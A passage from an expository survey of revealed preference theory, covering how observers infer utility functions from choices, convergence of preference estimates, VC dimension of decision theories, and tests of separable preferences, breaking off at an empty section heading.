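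Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing and likes Rome even more, but being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. For her, Rome is the option that needs splitting, so the question that vindicated Maurice may not vindicate her. Dreier could ask about every option in every pairing, but that would soon require a long list of hypothetical questions. An observer who relies on the answers is also no longer inferring preferences from behaviour alone.

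### Describing the options in advance

Mamou thinks the whole dispute falls outside the scope of decision theory, which assumes that the description of a decision problem already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if only Rome, mountaineering and home matter to him, but if avoiding cowardice matters too, he faces a different problem and solves it consistently. Choosing between these descriptions would require a separate theory, which Mamou recommends but does not supply.

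Bossert and Suzumura show how an observer can proceed once part of that task is done. The observer lists which options a social norm forbids on which menus. The chosen option then only has to be at least as good as the permitted alternatives. When the basket holds one apple, the norm forbids the guest from taking it, so taking nothing doesn't show that she dislikes apples. When it holds two, she takes one, and the observer learns that she prefers an apple to nothing.

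This works only if the observer has evidence for the list other than the choices it is meant to explain. Otherwise the observer could claim that a norm forbade everything the agent didn't choose, and any behaviour would count as consistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear.

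Their own approach is to state when choosing an option from one menu is the same as choosing it from another. For the guest, taking an apple from a basket of two is the same as taking one from a basket of ten, but taking the only apple is different. Treating an option as the same in every menu gives the ordinary theory, while treating it as different in every menu means that no choices could be inconsistent. The intermediate rule allows for manners, but some choices would still contradict it. If the guest strictly prefers taking an apple when there are two and taking nothing when there are ten, politeness about the last apple cannot explain the difference.

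Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that a failed test of consistency means that the agent is inconsistent, that the observer has not described the options as the agent sees them, or both, and that the test cannot show which. They add that an observer can never be certain of having included everything the agent cares about.

That conclusion is weaker than the critics' claim that the theory fits anything. Scientists often test several assumptions together, and they usually deal with this by testing one of them in another way. If the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, she should take it when she is alone. If Maurice is afraid of being a coward, he should also prefer a frightening diving trip to staying at home. The third premise of the objection is only that an agent *may* care about a difference, and tests like these can help show whether she does.

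### Physical outcomes only

Another restriction is to let utility depend only on physical results and not on the agent's own actions. Suppose the twitching robot could press a button that toggles a lamp, and the observer assumes that only the lamp's final state matters. The robot never presses the button. Its choice implies that on is at least as good as off when the lamp starts on, and that off is at least as good as on when the lamp starts off. Only indifference fits both choices, so if we exclude indifference, no utility function of this kind fits the robot's behaviour. If the robot instead made sure the lamp always ended up off, a preference for off would fit, and we could predict what it would do with the next lamp.

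Most of the restriction comes from choosing the lamp as the result that matters. Requiring a result to be physical rules out very little, since a twitch and the passing of time are physical too. Sen's guest contradicts herself if only what she eats matters, but if the apples left in the basket also matter, her two menus lead to four different results and she is consistent. The observer gets predictions by committing to a short list of features, but if the list is too short, sensible people will look inconsistent.

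### Simple utility functions

An observer could instead allow any utility function but favour those with short descriptions. A function that gives 1 to whatever an agent does must contain a complete description of the agent's behaviour, so it is no shorter than that description. For a strong chess program, a list of its moves in every position would be enormous, but "it tries to win" is short and, together with the rules of chess, helps predict moves in positions the observer has never seen. In the discussion that followed Shah's argument, several people suggested that describing something as a utility maximizer is useful only when this is shorter than describing its behaviour directly. It isn't shorter for the twitching robot, because "it always twitches" is already as short as any goal.

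Another difference is that Maurice's preferences are simpler to describe than Herb's. One sentence about cowardice covers Maurice's attitude to diving and rock climbing as well, but describing Herb's preferences takes a new entry for every pair of shares.

This reply restores predictions by adding an empirical claim that the agent's behaviour follows from simple goals. The axioms do not imply this claim, and the money pump argument does not support it, because an agent with very complicated preferences can still be consistent. The claim is also false of some agents. For example, a person who never lies follows a short rule, but describing her as pursuing some result in the world would be long and awkward. Which description is shortest also depends partly on the language the observer uses, and simplicity is even less help in telling an agent's goals from its mistakes.

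### Gambles

The remaining reply is that the theory concerns *expected* utility, which restricts choices between gambles even when the agent may rank the outcomes in any order. Suppose Ben likes coffee best, then tea, then water. He strictly prefers tea for certain to an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of water. He also strictly prefers a 20% chance of coffee to a 25% chance of tea, where each gamble otherwise gives him water. If coffee has utility 1 and water 0, the first preference requires tea's utility to be above 0.8. The second requires a quarter of tea's utility to be less than 0.2, so tea's utility must be below 0.8, and therefore no utilities for the three drinks fit both preferences.

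But perhaps Ben would be annoyed to end up with water after giving up a guaranteed cup of tea. If that outcome has a utility of −1 and tea has a utility of 0.7, the first gamble on coffee is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so he should take the tea. In the second pair, tea is worth 0.175 and coffee 0.2, so he should gamble on the coffee. Both preferences now maximize expected utility. The twitching robot escapes the restriction in the same way, because utility is assigned to histories that include its actions.

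Expected utility therefore constrains choices only when the same outcomes appear in different gambles, and the observer must again decide which outcomes count as the same. Once the outcomes are fixed, one number for tea determines every choice between gambles on the three drinks, as it did for Ana. Mamou notes that textbook problems about drawing coloured balls from an urn assume that people care about the money and not the colours. An experimenter can check this by swapping the colours while keeping the odds and prizes the same.

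## When more data lead to a single preference

Once an observer has decided which options count as the same, each new choice can rule out some utility functions. The shopper's purchases of (8, 2) and then (5, 2) did not show whether she preferred seven loaves and two litres of milk to fifteen litres of milk. Another purchase might settle that, but it would leave other pairs undecided. Whether even an endless record leads to a single preference depends on the kind of choices in it and on what the observer is willing to assume.

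### From demand to utility

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer already knows the shopper's demand function, which gives what the shopper would buy at any prices and income. Recovering a utility function from it is called the problem of *integrability* because the solution involves integrating a differential equation.

The method measures utility in money. The observer picks some reference prices and defines the utility of a bundle as the least money that would make the shopper as well off at those prices as the bundle does. To find this amount, the observer starts from prices and an income at which she buys the bundle. The observer then works out how her income would have to change to keep her equally well off while prices moved gradually to the reference prices. If milk goes up by a cent when she is buying four litres, she needs about four cents more. The demand function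 gives the number of litres at every step, so the observer can add up the changes. In symbols,

c′(t) = f((1 − t)p + t p̄, c(t)) · (p̄ − p), with c(0) = m.

Here f is the demand function, p and m are the prices and income at which she buys the bundle, p̄ is the list of reference prices, and c(t) is the income she needs after a fraction t of the move. The utility of the bundle is c(1).

Suppose a shopper always spends half her money on bread and half on milk. With $16, she buys 8 loaves and 2 litres, written (8, 2), when bread costs $1 and milk costs $4. The reference prices are $1 each, so only the price of milk has to change. When milk costs q dollars and her income is c dollars, she buys c/(2q) litres, so her income must change by c/(2q) per dollar of price change to keep her equally well off. This makes c proportional to √q. As the price of milk falls from $4 to $1, √q halves, so the income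 she needs falls from $16 to $8. With $8 at the reference prices she would buy (4, 4), so she must be indifferent between (8, 2) and (4, 4). The same calculation gives a bundle of a loaves and b litres a utility of 2√(ab).

The method works only if the demand function meets two conditions. Suppose the price of milk rises slightly and the shopper receives just enough extra money to afford her old bundle. Economists collect her responses to such changes, for every good and every price, in the Slutsky matrix, whose entries are

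sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ + fⱼ ∂fᵢ/∂m.

The matrix must be symmetric, which means that a compensated rise in the price of milk changes her bread purchases at the same rate as a compensated rise in the price of bread changes her milk purchases. Without symmetry, the income she needs after several price changes could depend on the order of those changes, so a bundle would not have a single utility. The matrix must also be negative semi-definite, which implies that a compensated rise in a good's price never makes her buy more of it. Hosoya (2022), in *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory*, proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for some preference to generate the demand function, if the shopper spends her whole budget and her purchases do not change too abruptly with prices and income.

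### One demand function, two preferences

Without that condition, even a complete demand function may not identify a single preference. Hosoya reports that Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, found two different preferences that generate the same continuous demand function.

If purchases change too steeply with income, the observer may find several answers to how much money the shopper needs, each corresponding to a different preference. These answers are solutions to a differential equation, which can have more than one solution if its right-hand side changes too steeply. For example, y′ = 2√y with y = 0 at t = 0 has the solutions y = 0 and y = t², because the square root rises infinitely steeply at zero.

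Demand is *income-Lipschitzian* if, within any limited range of positive prices and incomes, there is some number L such that an extra dollar never changes the shopper's bundle by more than L. Suppose an observer sees more and more purchases, at prices that eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible combination, and after each purchase picks any preference that rationalizes the record so far. In 1978, Mas-Colell proved that these preferences converge to the one that generated the shopper's demand if demand is income-Lipschitzian and also meets a boundary condition, which restricts what happens as a price approaches zero.

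Choices between pairs of bundles can distinguish preferences that purchases on a budget cannot. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, credit Mas-Colell's example to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. They explain that its two preferences agree on the rate at which the consumer would trade one good for another at the bundles she buys, so her purchases are the same under both. But the two preferences rank some pairs of bundles differently, so an observer could tell them apart by asking her to choose between the bundles in one of those pairs.

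Budgets with unusual shapes would work too. Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, let the shopper take bundle y, bundle z, or anything that contains no more of any good than one of those two. If she always wants more, she will take y or z, so the menu amounts to a choice between them. But they point out that she might take z every time and still be indifferent between them.

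### How a long record can mislead

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) work with pairwise choices, allow for this kind of hidden indifference, and assume that preferences are continuous. If an observer knew, from infinite data, how an agent ranked all the fractions between 0 and 1, continuity would determine the ranking of every other number in that range, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to each of them. Even a long finite record may not come close to determining the full ranking.

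Suppose Omar prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1. The observer has never offered him 0 and considers a utility function uₖ that equals 1 at 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at 1/k, and then climbs in a straight line back to 1 at 1:

- uₖ(x) = 1 − kx if x is at most 1/k
- uₖ(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) if x is larger.

If Omar has chosen only between tenths (0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), then u₁₀ fits all his choices, because it rises from 0.1 onwards. If the observer then offers him 0.01 or 0.5 and he takes 0.5, this rules out u₁₀, which gives 0.01 a utility of 0.9 and 0.5 a utility of only about 0.44. But u₁₀₀ fits the new choice and all the old ones. Any finite experiment that leaves out 0 has a smallest number, and the observer can always choose k large enough to put the dip below that number, so more data push the dip towards 0 but never remove it.

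All these utility functions rank 0 and 1 as tied for the best option, although Omar thinks 0 is the worst. As k grows, the preferences they represent converge to one that ranks the positive numbers correctly but treats 0 as equal to every other number. This limit isn't transitive, since 0.9 ties with 0 and 0 ties with 0.1, but 0.9 is better than 0.1.

Offering Omar 0 would fix this example, but not the general problem. Chambers and colleagues prove that, for any preference the agent has and any experiments the observer runs, some sequence of preferences fits all the choices but converges to total indifference. In Omar's case, the utility functions could swing up and down between the numbers the observer has tried. As those numbers get closer together, the swings get narrower, until every number has both very good and very bad numbers right next to it.

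### Conditions for convergence

To rule out such cases, Chambers and colleagues restrict both the experiments and the preferences that the observer considers. "Convergence" here means roughly that similar preferences lead to similar choices. If the limit preference ranks x strictly above y, then all preferences far enough along the sequence rank x above y, and also rank options very close to x above options very close to y.

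A preference is *locally strict* if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′ arbitrarily close to x and y with x′ strictly better than y′. A shopper who is indifferent between all bundles with more than ten loaves violates this, because two bundles with twenty loaves each are tied, and so are all the bundles near them. Local strictness extends local non-satiation to options other than bundles of goods.

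Local strictness ensures that a wrong preference eventually conflicts with some choice. Suppose one locally strict preference ranks x at least as high as y, and a second ranks y strictly above x. By continuity, the second also ranks options near y strictly above options near x. By local strictness, the first ranks some option near x strictly above some option near y, and by continuity this ranking also holds for the options around them. The two preferences therefore strictly disagree on a whole region of pairs. Once the observer offers the agent a pair from this region, the agent's choice contradicts one of the preferences. Without local strictness, the first preference might have only ties where the second has strict rankings, and the choices of an agent who followed the second would never contradict the first.

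The experiments are *exhaustive* if the options in them come arbitrarily close to every possible option, leaving no region unexplored, and the agent eventually chooses between every two options that the observer uses.

A class of preferences is *closed* if no sequence in it can converge to a preference outside it. The set of all locally strict preferences is not closed. Each of the functions uₖ represents a locally strict preference, but their limit does not, because 0 ties with every number near 0.5, and every positive number near 0 is worse than those numbers. To exclude the misleading sequence, the observer has to start with a smaller class.

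Suppose these conditions hold, along with a technical condition on the set of options, and that at every stage some preference in the class rationalizes all the choices so far. Chambers and colleagues prove that if the observer picks any such preference at each stage, the picks converge to a preference in the class, and this limit is the same whichever ones the observer picks. If the agent chooses without error according to a preference in the class, the limit is that preference.

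The proof tracks the set of preferences in the class that still fit the record. This set can only shrink as the record grows. Closedness ensures that at least one preference fits all the choices, and local strictness ensures that no more than one does. Therefore, if no preference in the class fits all the agent's choices, some finite part of the record is enough to show it. The observer never needs to see indifference directly, because a locally strict preference has strict rankings arbitrarily close to any tie.

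Many familiar assumptions lead to suitable classes. For gambles over a fixed list of prizes, the observer can use the class of all expected utility preferences except total indifference. For bundles, the observer need only assume that the agent strictly prefers more of every good and satisfies a weak form of transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, y is strictly better than z, and z is at least as good as w, then x is at least as good as w. The observer can also estimate preferences within a broad class and check a narrower theory afterwards. If someone discounts future consumption by the same percentage each year, the estimates will approach a preference with that property even if the observer never assumed it.

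Chambers and colleagues use the weak form of transitivity because ordinary transitivity can fail in the limit, as it did in Omar's case. They adapt an example by Birgit Grodal in which many indifference curves squeeze together at one bundle, which contains half a unit of each of two goods. A transitive preference can fit any finite record that leaves out this bundle, by keeping the curves slightly apart. In the limit the curves meet, so the bundle ties with every bundle on each of them, even though bundles on different curves do not tie with one another. One remedy is to keep the curves from meeting by assuming that an extra unit of any good adds at least some fixed amount to utility and at most some larger fixed amount.

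### Choosers who make mistakes

The theorem above assumes that agents never choose an option they like less. If they sometimes do, there may be no preference in the class that fits all the observed choices. For this case, Chambers and colleagues use the *Kemeny estimator*, which selects the preference in the class that is inconsistent with the fewest observed choices.

Suppose the observer repeatedly offers Ana tea or a gamble that gives her coffee with some probability and water otherwise. She takes the tea when the chance of coffee is 20%, 40%, 60% or 65%, and the gamble when it is 50%, 80% or 90%. If coffee has utility 1 and water 0, she should take the tea whenever its utility is greater than the chance of coffee. No utility for tea explains all seven choices, because she gambled at 50% but not at 60%. If tea has a utility of 0.7, only the gamble at 50% was a mistake. If it has a utility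 of 0.45, she made two mistakes, at 60% and 65%. Any utility between 0.65 and 0.8 implies one mistake, and any other implies at least two, so the estimator places tea's utility in that range.

The convergence result assumes that the observer draws pairs at random, in a way that can reach every part of the set of options and almost never produces a tie. The class must again be closed and contain only locally strict preferences. The agent must be more likely than not to choose the preferred option from every pair without a tie. Chambers and colleagues prove that the estimate then converges to the agent's preference *in probability*, meaning that the chance that it lies within any given distance of that preference approaches 100%.

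This works because any wrong preference strictly disagrees with the right one on some region of pairs. On those pairs, the agent follows the right preference more than half the time, so in a long record more choices contradict the wrong preference than the right one. The observer doesn't need to know how often the agent errs, and errors can be more common for some pairs than for others. But the agent must follow the right preference more than half the time on each kind of pair. If Ana misjudges small probabilities so badly that she usually chooses the gamble she would like less, the estimated preference will rank that gamble higher.

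Closedness matters even more when choices contain errors. For many common sets of options, every finite record of choices has some locally strict preference that fits it perfectly, mistakes included, so an observer who allowed all such preferences would fit the noise.

### From a ranking to a utility function

Even if the estimated preferences converge to the right one, the utility functions that represent them may not. Ana's utilities are 1 for coffee, 0.7 for tea and 0 for water. Dividing them all by 100 and adding 10 gives 10.01, 10.007 and 10, which represent the same preferences between gambles. As the divisor grows, all three utilities approach 10, so the utility functions converge to one that represents total indifference, even though the preference they represent along the way never changes.

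*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives a version of this example to show that identifying a utility function in the usual sense is not enough to recover it from finite data. Fixing the scale arbitrarily may not help, because the utilities in the paper's version always have the same sum of squares and still converge to a constant.

An observer can avoid the problem by fixing the utilities of two outcomes that the agent does not rank equally, such as 0 for water and 1 for coffee. This is easiest when the observer knows in advance which outcome is better, as with money. Chambers and colleagues assign 0 to the smallest possible payment and 1 to the largest. They prove that, for a broad class of preferences over gambles with money prizes, the utility functions converge whenever the preferences do. If the agent maximizes expected utility but has to judge the odds herself,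 as in a bet on a horse race, the observer can recover both her probabilities and her utility for money.

Certainty equivalents work in a similar way. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount of money that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. If Ana is indifferent between $40 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, the toss gets a utility of 40. Since more money is always better, each gamble has only one certainty equivalent, and similar preferences give similar certainty equivalents.

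Mas-Colell had already shown that one can assign a utility function to every continuous preference so that similar preferences get similar functions. But he doubted that there was a simple way to construct these functions, and they need not have the form an economist wants. A function that ranks gambles correctly but doesn't value each one at the average utility of its prizes is not much use for measuring Ana's attitude to risk.

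Chambers and colleagues also recover utility functions from choices with errors, but under stronger assumptions. When estimating preferences, they allow the agent's accuracy to fall towards 50% as two options become almost equally good. For utility functions, they require her accuracy to stay above some fixed level greater than 50% however close the options are, which is a demanding assumption for anyone who finds close decisions hard.

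### What a finite record can settle

Even when more data lead to a single preference, part of the ranking can remain unknown after any finite number of choices. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, consider a shopper with smooth preferences who always wants more of each good and strictly prefers mixtures to extremes. They assume that the bundles she buys eventually come arbitrarily close to every bundle in some region. For any two bundles in the region that she does not find equally good, a finite number of purchases is enough to show which one she prefers, but their theorem gives no bound on that number. After any fixed number of purchases, her preference between some pairs of bundles is still undetermined.

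Predicting what she will buy is easier. Kübler and colleagues show that, for any closed and bounded range of prices within the region they study, an observer who sees enough purchases can predict her demand at all those prices to within any chosen margin. The observer may still be unable to rank some pairs of bundles, but the prediction only needs to be close to the bundle she will buy.

All these results assume that the preference stays the same as the record grows, and that the agent keeps facing new kinds of choices. A shopper whose local prices barely change may produce thousands of receipts without revealing how she would respond if the price of milk doubled. Kübler and colleagues say that their results are not directly applicable to empirical work because of measurement error and changing tastes. They still think it is important to know when identification is possible in principle,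 because if it were impossible, trying to estimate preferences without assuming a particular formula would be futile.

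## How assumptions about preferences cut the data needed

An observer who assumes only that an agent has some ranking of the options must find where every option falls in it. If the observer also assumes something about the form of the utility function, one choice can help predict many others, so a few hundred choices, or even ten, can be enough where thousands would otherwise be needed.

### Additive separability

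Suppose laptops differ in weight, screen, battery and colour, and each attribute has five levels. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible laptops and, ignoring ties, 625! ways to rank them. If an observer asks a customer which of two laptops she prefers, her answer rules out at most half of the remaining rankings in the worst case. The observer therefore needs at least log₂(625!) answers in the worst case, or about 4,909. The observer can get close to this minimum by adding laptops to the ranking one at a time, comparing each with the laptop in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. This never takes more than 5,227 answers.

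Preferences are *additively separable* if the utility of an option is the sum of separate utilities of its parts:

U = v₁(weight) + v₂(screen) + v₃(battery) + v₄(colour).

The observer now has to find twenty numbers, five for each attribute. Adding the same amount to all five numbers for one attribute doesn't change the ranking, so the observer can set one number for each attribute to zero, which leaves sixteen. The unit is also arbitrary, so the observer can fix one more number, which leaves fifteen.

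Additivity also makes many questions redundant. If the customer prefers a light red laptop to a heavy blue one when both have the same screen and battery, she must have the same preference for every other screen and battery they could share. The 195,000 pairs of laptops therefore yield only 97,240 different questions. Each question corresponds to a flat boundary through the sixteen-dimensional space of possible values, and each region between the boundaries corresponds to one ranking. A standard formula shows that there are fewer than 2²¹⁰ regions, so the minimum number of answers falls from about 4,909 to at most 210. The observer may need more than the minimum, because there may be no question that splits the remaining rankings evenly.

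### Ten gambles

Expected utility is even more restrictive when there are few prizes. Ana's utilities for coffee, tea and water were 1, 0.7 and 0. An observer who knows only how she ranks the drinks can find the utility of tea by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie:

1. The observer offers tea or a 50% chance of coffee (and otherwise water). Ana takes the tea, so its utility is at least 0.5.
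2. The observer raises the chance of coffee to 75%. She takes the gamble, so the utility of tea is at most 0.75.
3. The observer tries 62.5%, halfway between the two. She takes the tea, so its utility is at least 0.625.

After ten questions, the observer knows that the utility of tea is between 0.6992 and 0.7002, a range of 1/1024.

This predicts nearly all her other choices between gambles on the three drinks. Suppose one gamble gives her a 30% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of tea, while another gives her 50% and 10%. The first gamble's chance of coffee is 20 percentage points lower and its chance of tea is 30 points higher, so she prefers it if tea's utility is above 2/3, which it is. Every such choice has a threshold like this, unless one gamble is better whatever tea's utility is. The observer is unsure only when the threshold falls in that last range of width 1/1024.

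As Chambers and colleagues note, the observer can also identify an expected utility preference from choices among a small set of similar gambles, without covering the whole range of probabilities, if the probability of every prize varies a little within the set.

Assuming expected utility alone saves less data when there are more prizes. For 625 laptops, the observer would need 623 utilities, which would take 6,230 answers at ten gambles each. That is more answers than it took to rank the laptops, although the observer would also learn how the customer chooses between gambles. If the utilities are also additively separable, the observer needs only fifteen numbers. The observer can identify the customer's best and worst level of each attribute with 24 comparisons, then measure the fifteen numbers with 150 gambles.

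But this requires more than an additive ranking. Suppose one coin toss gives the customer either a laptop with a good screen and a good battery or one with a bad screen and a bad battery. A second toss gives her either a good screen with a bad battery or a bad screen with a good battery. If the utilities that describe her choices between gambles are additive, she must be indifferent between the tosses. Someone anxious to avoid a laptop that is bad in both ways would prefer the second toss, even if her ranking of the laptops themselves is additive.

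Halving the range is also sensitive to mistakes. If Ana mistakenly takes the gamble at 50% on the first question, all the later questions will be about chances below 50%. She will take the tea every time, and the observer will conclude that its utility is just under 0.5. Repeating each question guards against this but adds back some of the questions that halving saved.

### How many choices a theory can always explain

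In these examples, fewer possible rankings meant fewer questions. When there are infinitely many possible preferences, we need another measure of how restrictive a theory is. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) introduces one with a story about a theorist and a journal editor. The theorist runs an experiment and reports that her theory explains all the subject's choices. The editor worries that she picked questions for which the theory could have explained any answers.

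The *VC dimension* of a theory, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of binary choices for which the theory can explain every possible pattern of answers. If an experiment contains more choices than that, at least one pattern of answers would refute the theory, no matter which choices it includes.

The set of all complete and transitive preferences over numbers has infinite VC dimension. If the questions are 1 or 2, 3 or 4, 5 or 6, and so on, no option comes up twice, so some ranking fits any set of answers. An experimenter could still refute transitivity with three questions about the same three options, because the VC dimension describes the questions most favourable to the theory.

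Basu and Echenique give single-peaked preferences, where there is one ideal point and options get worse as they move away from it in either direction, as an example of a theory with a small VC dimension. The example also needs the assumption that options equally far from the ideal are equally good. Someone with such preferences over room temperatures prefers 16°C to 20°C only if her ideal is below 18°C, and 24°C to 18°C only if it is above 21°C, so she can't have both preferences. Similar reasoning rules out some pattern of answers for any two questions, so the VC dimension is 1. Without the equal-distance assumption, it is infinite. The theorist could ask about 10°C or 30°C, then 12°C or 28°C, then 14°C or 26°C, and so on towards 20°C. Someone whose ideal is 20°C can prefer both temperatures in each pair to both in the pair before and still rank the two within each pair either way, so every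 pattern of answers is possible.

Basu and Echenique's main results are about bets on events whose probabilities the agent must judge for herself, such as which of ten horses will win a race. Each possible winner is a *state of the world*. To isolate the role of beliefs, they assume that the agent is risk-neutral, so that money serves as utility. They compare three theories:

- Under **expected utility**, the agent assigns a probability to each state and maximizes the average payoff.
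- Under **Choquet expected utility**, she gives each event a weight, and the weights of two events that exclude each other need not add up to the weight of either one happening.
- Under **max–min expected utility**, she has a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by the one that gives it the lowest average payoff.

Economists developed the last two theories because many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds in ways that no single probability distribution can explain.

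| Theory | How the VC dimension grows | Choices needed with 10 states | With 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | In proportion to the number of states | 11 | 21 |
| Choquet | Exponentially | More than 250 | More than 180,000 |
| Max–min | Infinite from three states on | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The figure for Choquet expected utility comes from the 252 ways to pick five of the ten horses. For each group, the theorist asks whether the agent would rather have $1 if one of the five wins or 50 cents for certain. The theory requires only that an event never gets less weight than a smaller event it contains. None of the 252 groups contains another, so the agent can give them any weights between 0 and 1, and the theory can explain any answers. Expected utility rules out some answers because the chances that the winner is among the first five horses and among the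 other five add up to 1, so the agent cannot strictly prefer the 50 cents to both bets.

With three horses, we can draw each probability distribution as a point in a triangle. A max–min agent's distributions form a region of the triangle, such as a disc. Her choice between a bet and a sure payment can depend on whether the region includes a particular sliver at the disc's edge. Since we can remove any combination of slivers, the theory can fit any choices she makes between any number of such pairs. With two horses, the region is an interval, which has only two ends to adjust, and the VC dimension is 2. Limiting the region to a fixed number of corners also makes the VC dimension finite.

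A theory's VC dimension can be infinite even if the theory has only one unknown number, as Basu and Echenique point out. For example, suppose the utility of x is sin(ax), where a is unknown. For any number of suitably spaced points, an observer can choose a large value of a that makes the utility positive or negative at each point as needed, and so explain any choices between those points and zero.

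### Predicting new choices

The VC dimension also determines whether an observer can learn to predict an agent's choices from a random sample. If d is the VC dimension, the observer needs a number of choices of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

to predict all but a fraction ε of new choices, except with probability δ. The new choices must come from the same distribution as the old ones. To predict 99% of choices with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,300 choices for expected utility with ten states if we use ten for d, and at least 25,500 for Choquet expected utility. Both figures leave out a constant factor. Ana needed far fewer because the observer could choose each question in light of her previous answers.

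When the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for every preference the theory allows and every way of drawing the questions. Basu and Echenique warn that this can lead to overfitting, where a flexible theory fits past choices closely but predicts new ones badly. Estimates can still converge to each agent's preference, as the convergence theorems for broad classes of preferences show, but the rate can differ between agents and be arbitrarily slow.

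Chambers and colleagues give a rate for their Kemeny estimator, which picks the preference that conflicts with the fewest observed choices. Suppose the observer wants an estimate within a distance η of the agent's preference, again with probability at least 1 − δ. Let r(η) be the smallest amount by which the expected share of choices that a preference explains can fall when it is at least η away from the right one. If the VC dimension is finite and the conditions for convergence hold, the necessary sample is at most of the order of

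ln(1/δ) / r(η)².

Suppose Ana follows her preference 70% of the time, and a rival preference disagrees with hers on 5% of the questions. On those questions, her preference matches 70% of her choices and the rival matches 30%, so the rival matches 2 percentage points fewer overall. So r is 0.02 and 1/r² is 2,500. If the rival disagrees on only 2.5% of the questions, the difference halves and 1/r² rises to 10,000, so detecting it takes four times as many choices.

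### Learning from purchases

*Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2024) restates a similar result for shoppers, which Beigman and Vohra proved in 2006. Suppose a shopper's purchases never change faster with her income than some known rate. An algorithm can then use her purchases at randomly drawn prices to find a demand function that predicts her purchases to within an average error ε, except with probability δ. The number of purchases it needs grows only as a power of 1/ε and 1/δ.

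That power can be large, however. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, extend the theorem to purchases that change at a limited rate L with both prices and income. With ℓ goods, a sufficient number of purchases is of the order of

(1/ε²) · [(L/ε)^(ℓ+1) · ln²(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)].

As ε gets small, halving it multiplies this bound by at least 32 with two goods and by at least 8,192 with ten.

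Assuming more about the form of a utility function makes it easier to infer. Basu and Echenique mention work on linear utility functions, in a literature that includes a 2014 paper by Balcan and colleagues. If a shopper's utility is linear, each extra loaf of bread is worth the same to her as the last, so she spends everything on whichever good gives her more utility per dollar. If she buys only bread when a loaf costs twice as much as a litre of milk, a loaf is worth at least two litres to her. With two goods, an observer has to find only this one exchange rate, and one who could set the prices could repeatedly halve the range of possible values, as with Ana's tea.

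An economist who knows the formula for utility but not the numbers in it can adjust the numbers until they fit the observed purchases. Grześkiewicz's *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (2025) uses an algorithm that starts with a guess and finds the cheapest bundle that would give the shopper at least as much utility as the one she bought. If the guess is right, she could not have got that utility for less, so the algorithm changes the numbers to close any gap between the costs of the two bundles. It recovered the true numbers from simulated purchases without noise, but those purchases were generated with the same formula that the algorithm assumed.

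### Testing separability

Economists often assume a weaker kind of separability. Preferences are *weakly separable* if the goods fall into groups and the shopper's ranking of bundles within each group doesn't depend on what she has from the others. Her utility then has the form F(U₁(food), U₂(clothing), …), where F can be any increasing function, not just a sum. An economist can then study food purchases without knowing what clothes the shopper bought. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, argues that every empirical study of consumption relies on some such assumption, because it always leaves out other goods, other years or the choice between work and leisure. He adds that economists almost never test it.

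There is good reason to assume some structure in preferences, because GARP rules out very little when there are many goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the share of all possible ways to divide a shopper's budgets that would pass the test. In one example with two purchases, the share is about 82% with two goods and 95% with three. They prove that it approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, if the number of purchases stays fixed and relative prices keep varying within limits. A shopper violates GARP only if she tilts her spending towards goods whose relative prices fit a cycle of revealed preferences, and when there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money too thinly for that.

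They also simulated ten purchases of 24 goods, with prices that varied about as much as in grocery records from Denver. These are the shares of possible behaviour that passed:

| Assumption | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Any utility function | 99.96% |
| Weakly separable, 3 groups of 8 goods | At most 73% |
| Additively separable, 3 groups of 8 goods | 66% |
| Weakly separable, 6 groups of 4 goods | At most 7% |
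| Additively separable, 6 groups of 4 goods | 0.5% |

The figures for weak separability are upper limits because Crawford and Tian checked only that purchases satisfied GARP overall and within each group. Quah (2014), in *A test for weakly separable preferences*, shows that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. His exact test checks whether the shopper's food bundles, clothing bundles and complete purchases can each be ranked so that the three rankings are consistent with one another and with her spending. He also gives an example of purchases that fit a concave utility function and a weakly separable one, but no function that is both. Assuming concavity can therefore add a restriction to weak separability, although it adds none to GARP for ordinary budgets.

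A computer can test additive separability quickly, using linear inequalities like those in Afriat's theorem. But Echenique proves that testing weak separability is NP-complete, even with only nine goods. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but a method that always quickly decided whether one exists would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that computer scientists widely regard as intractable.

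The difficulty comes from separability. If the purchases don't reveal which of two food bundles the shopper prefers, the observer can try either order but must then use it wherever the two bundles appear, whatever other goods come with them. An order that resolves one conflict may create another. Echenique shows how to construct purchases for which choosing these orders is like choosing true or false for each variable in a logic puzzle. A separable utility function then exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

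Echenique concludes that no test of separability can be practical on large data sets. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) makes this point about a different NP-complete test, which took only seconds for each market in the data. Gauthier and colleagues describe mixed-integer programming as an efficient way to test separability on small and medium-sized data sets.

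### How far from separable

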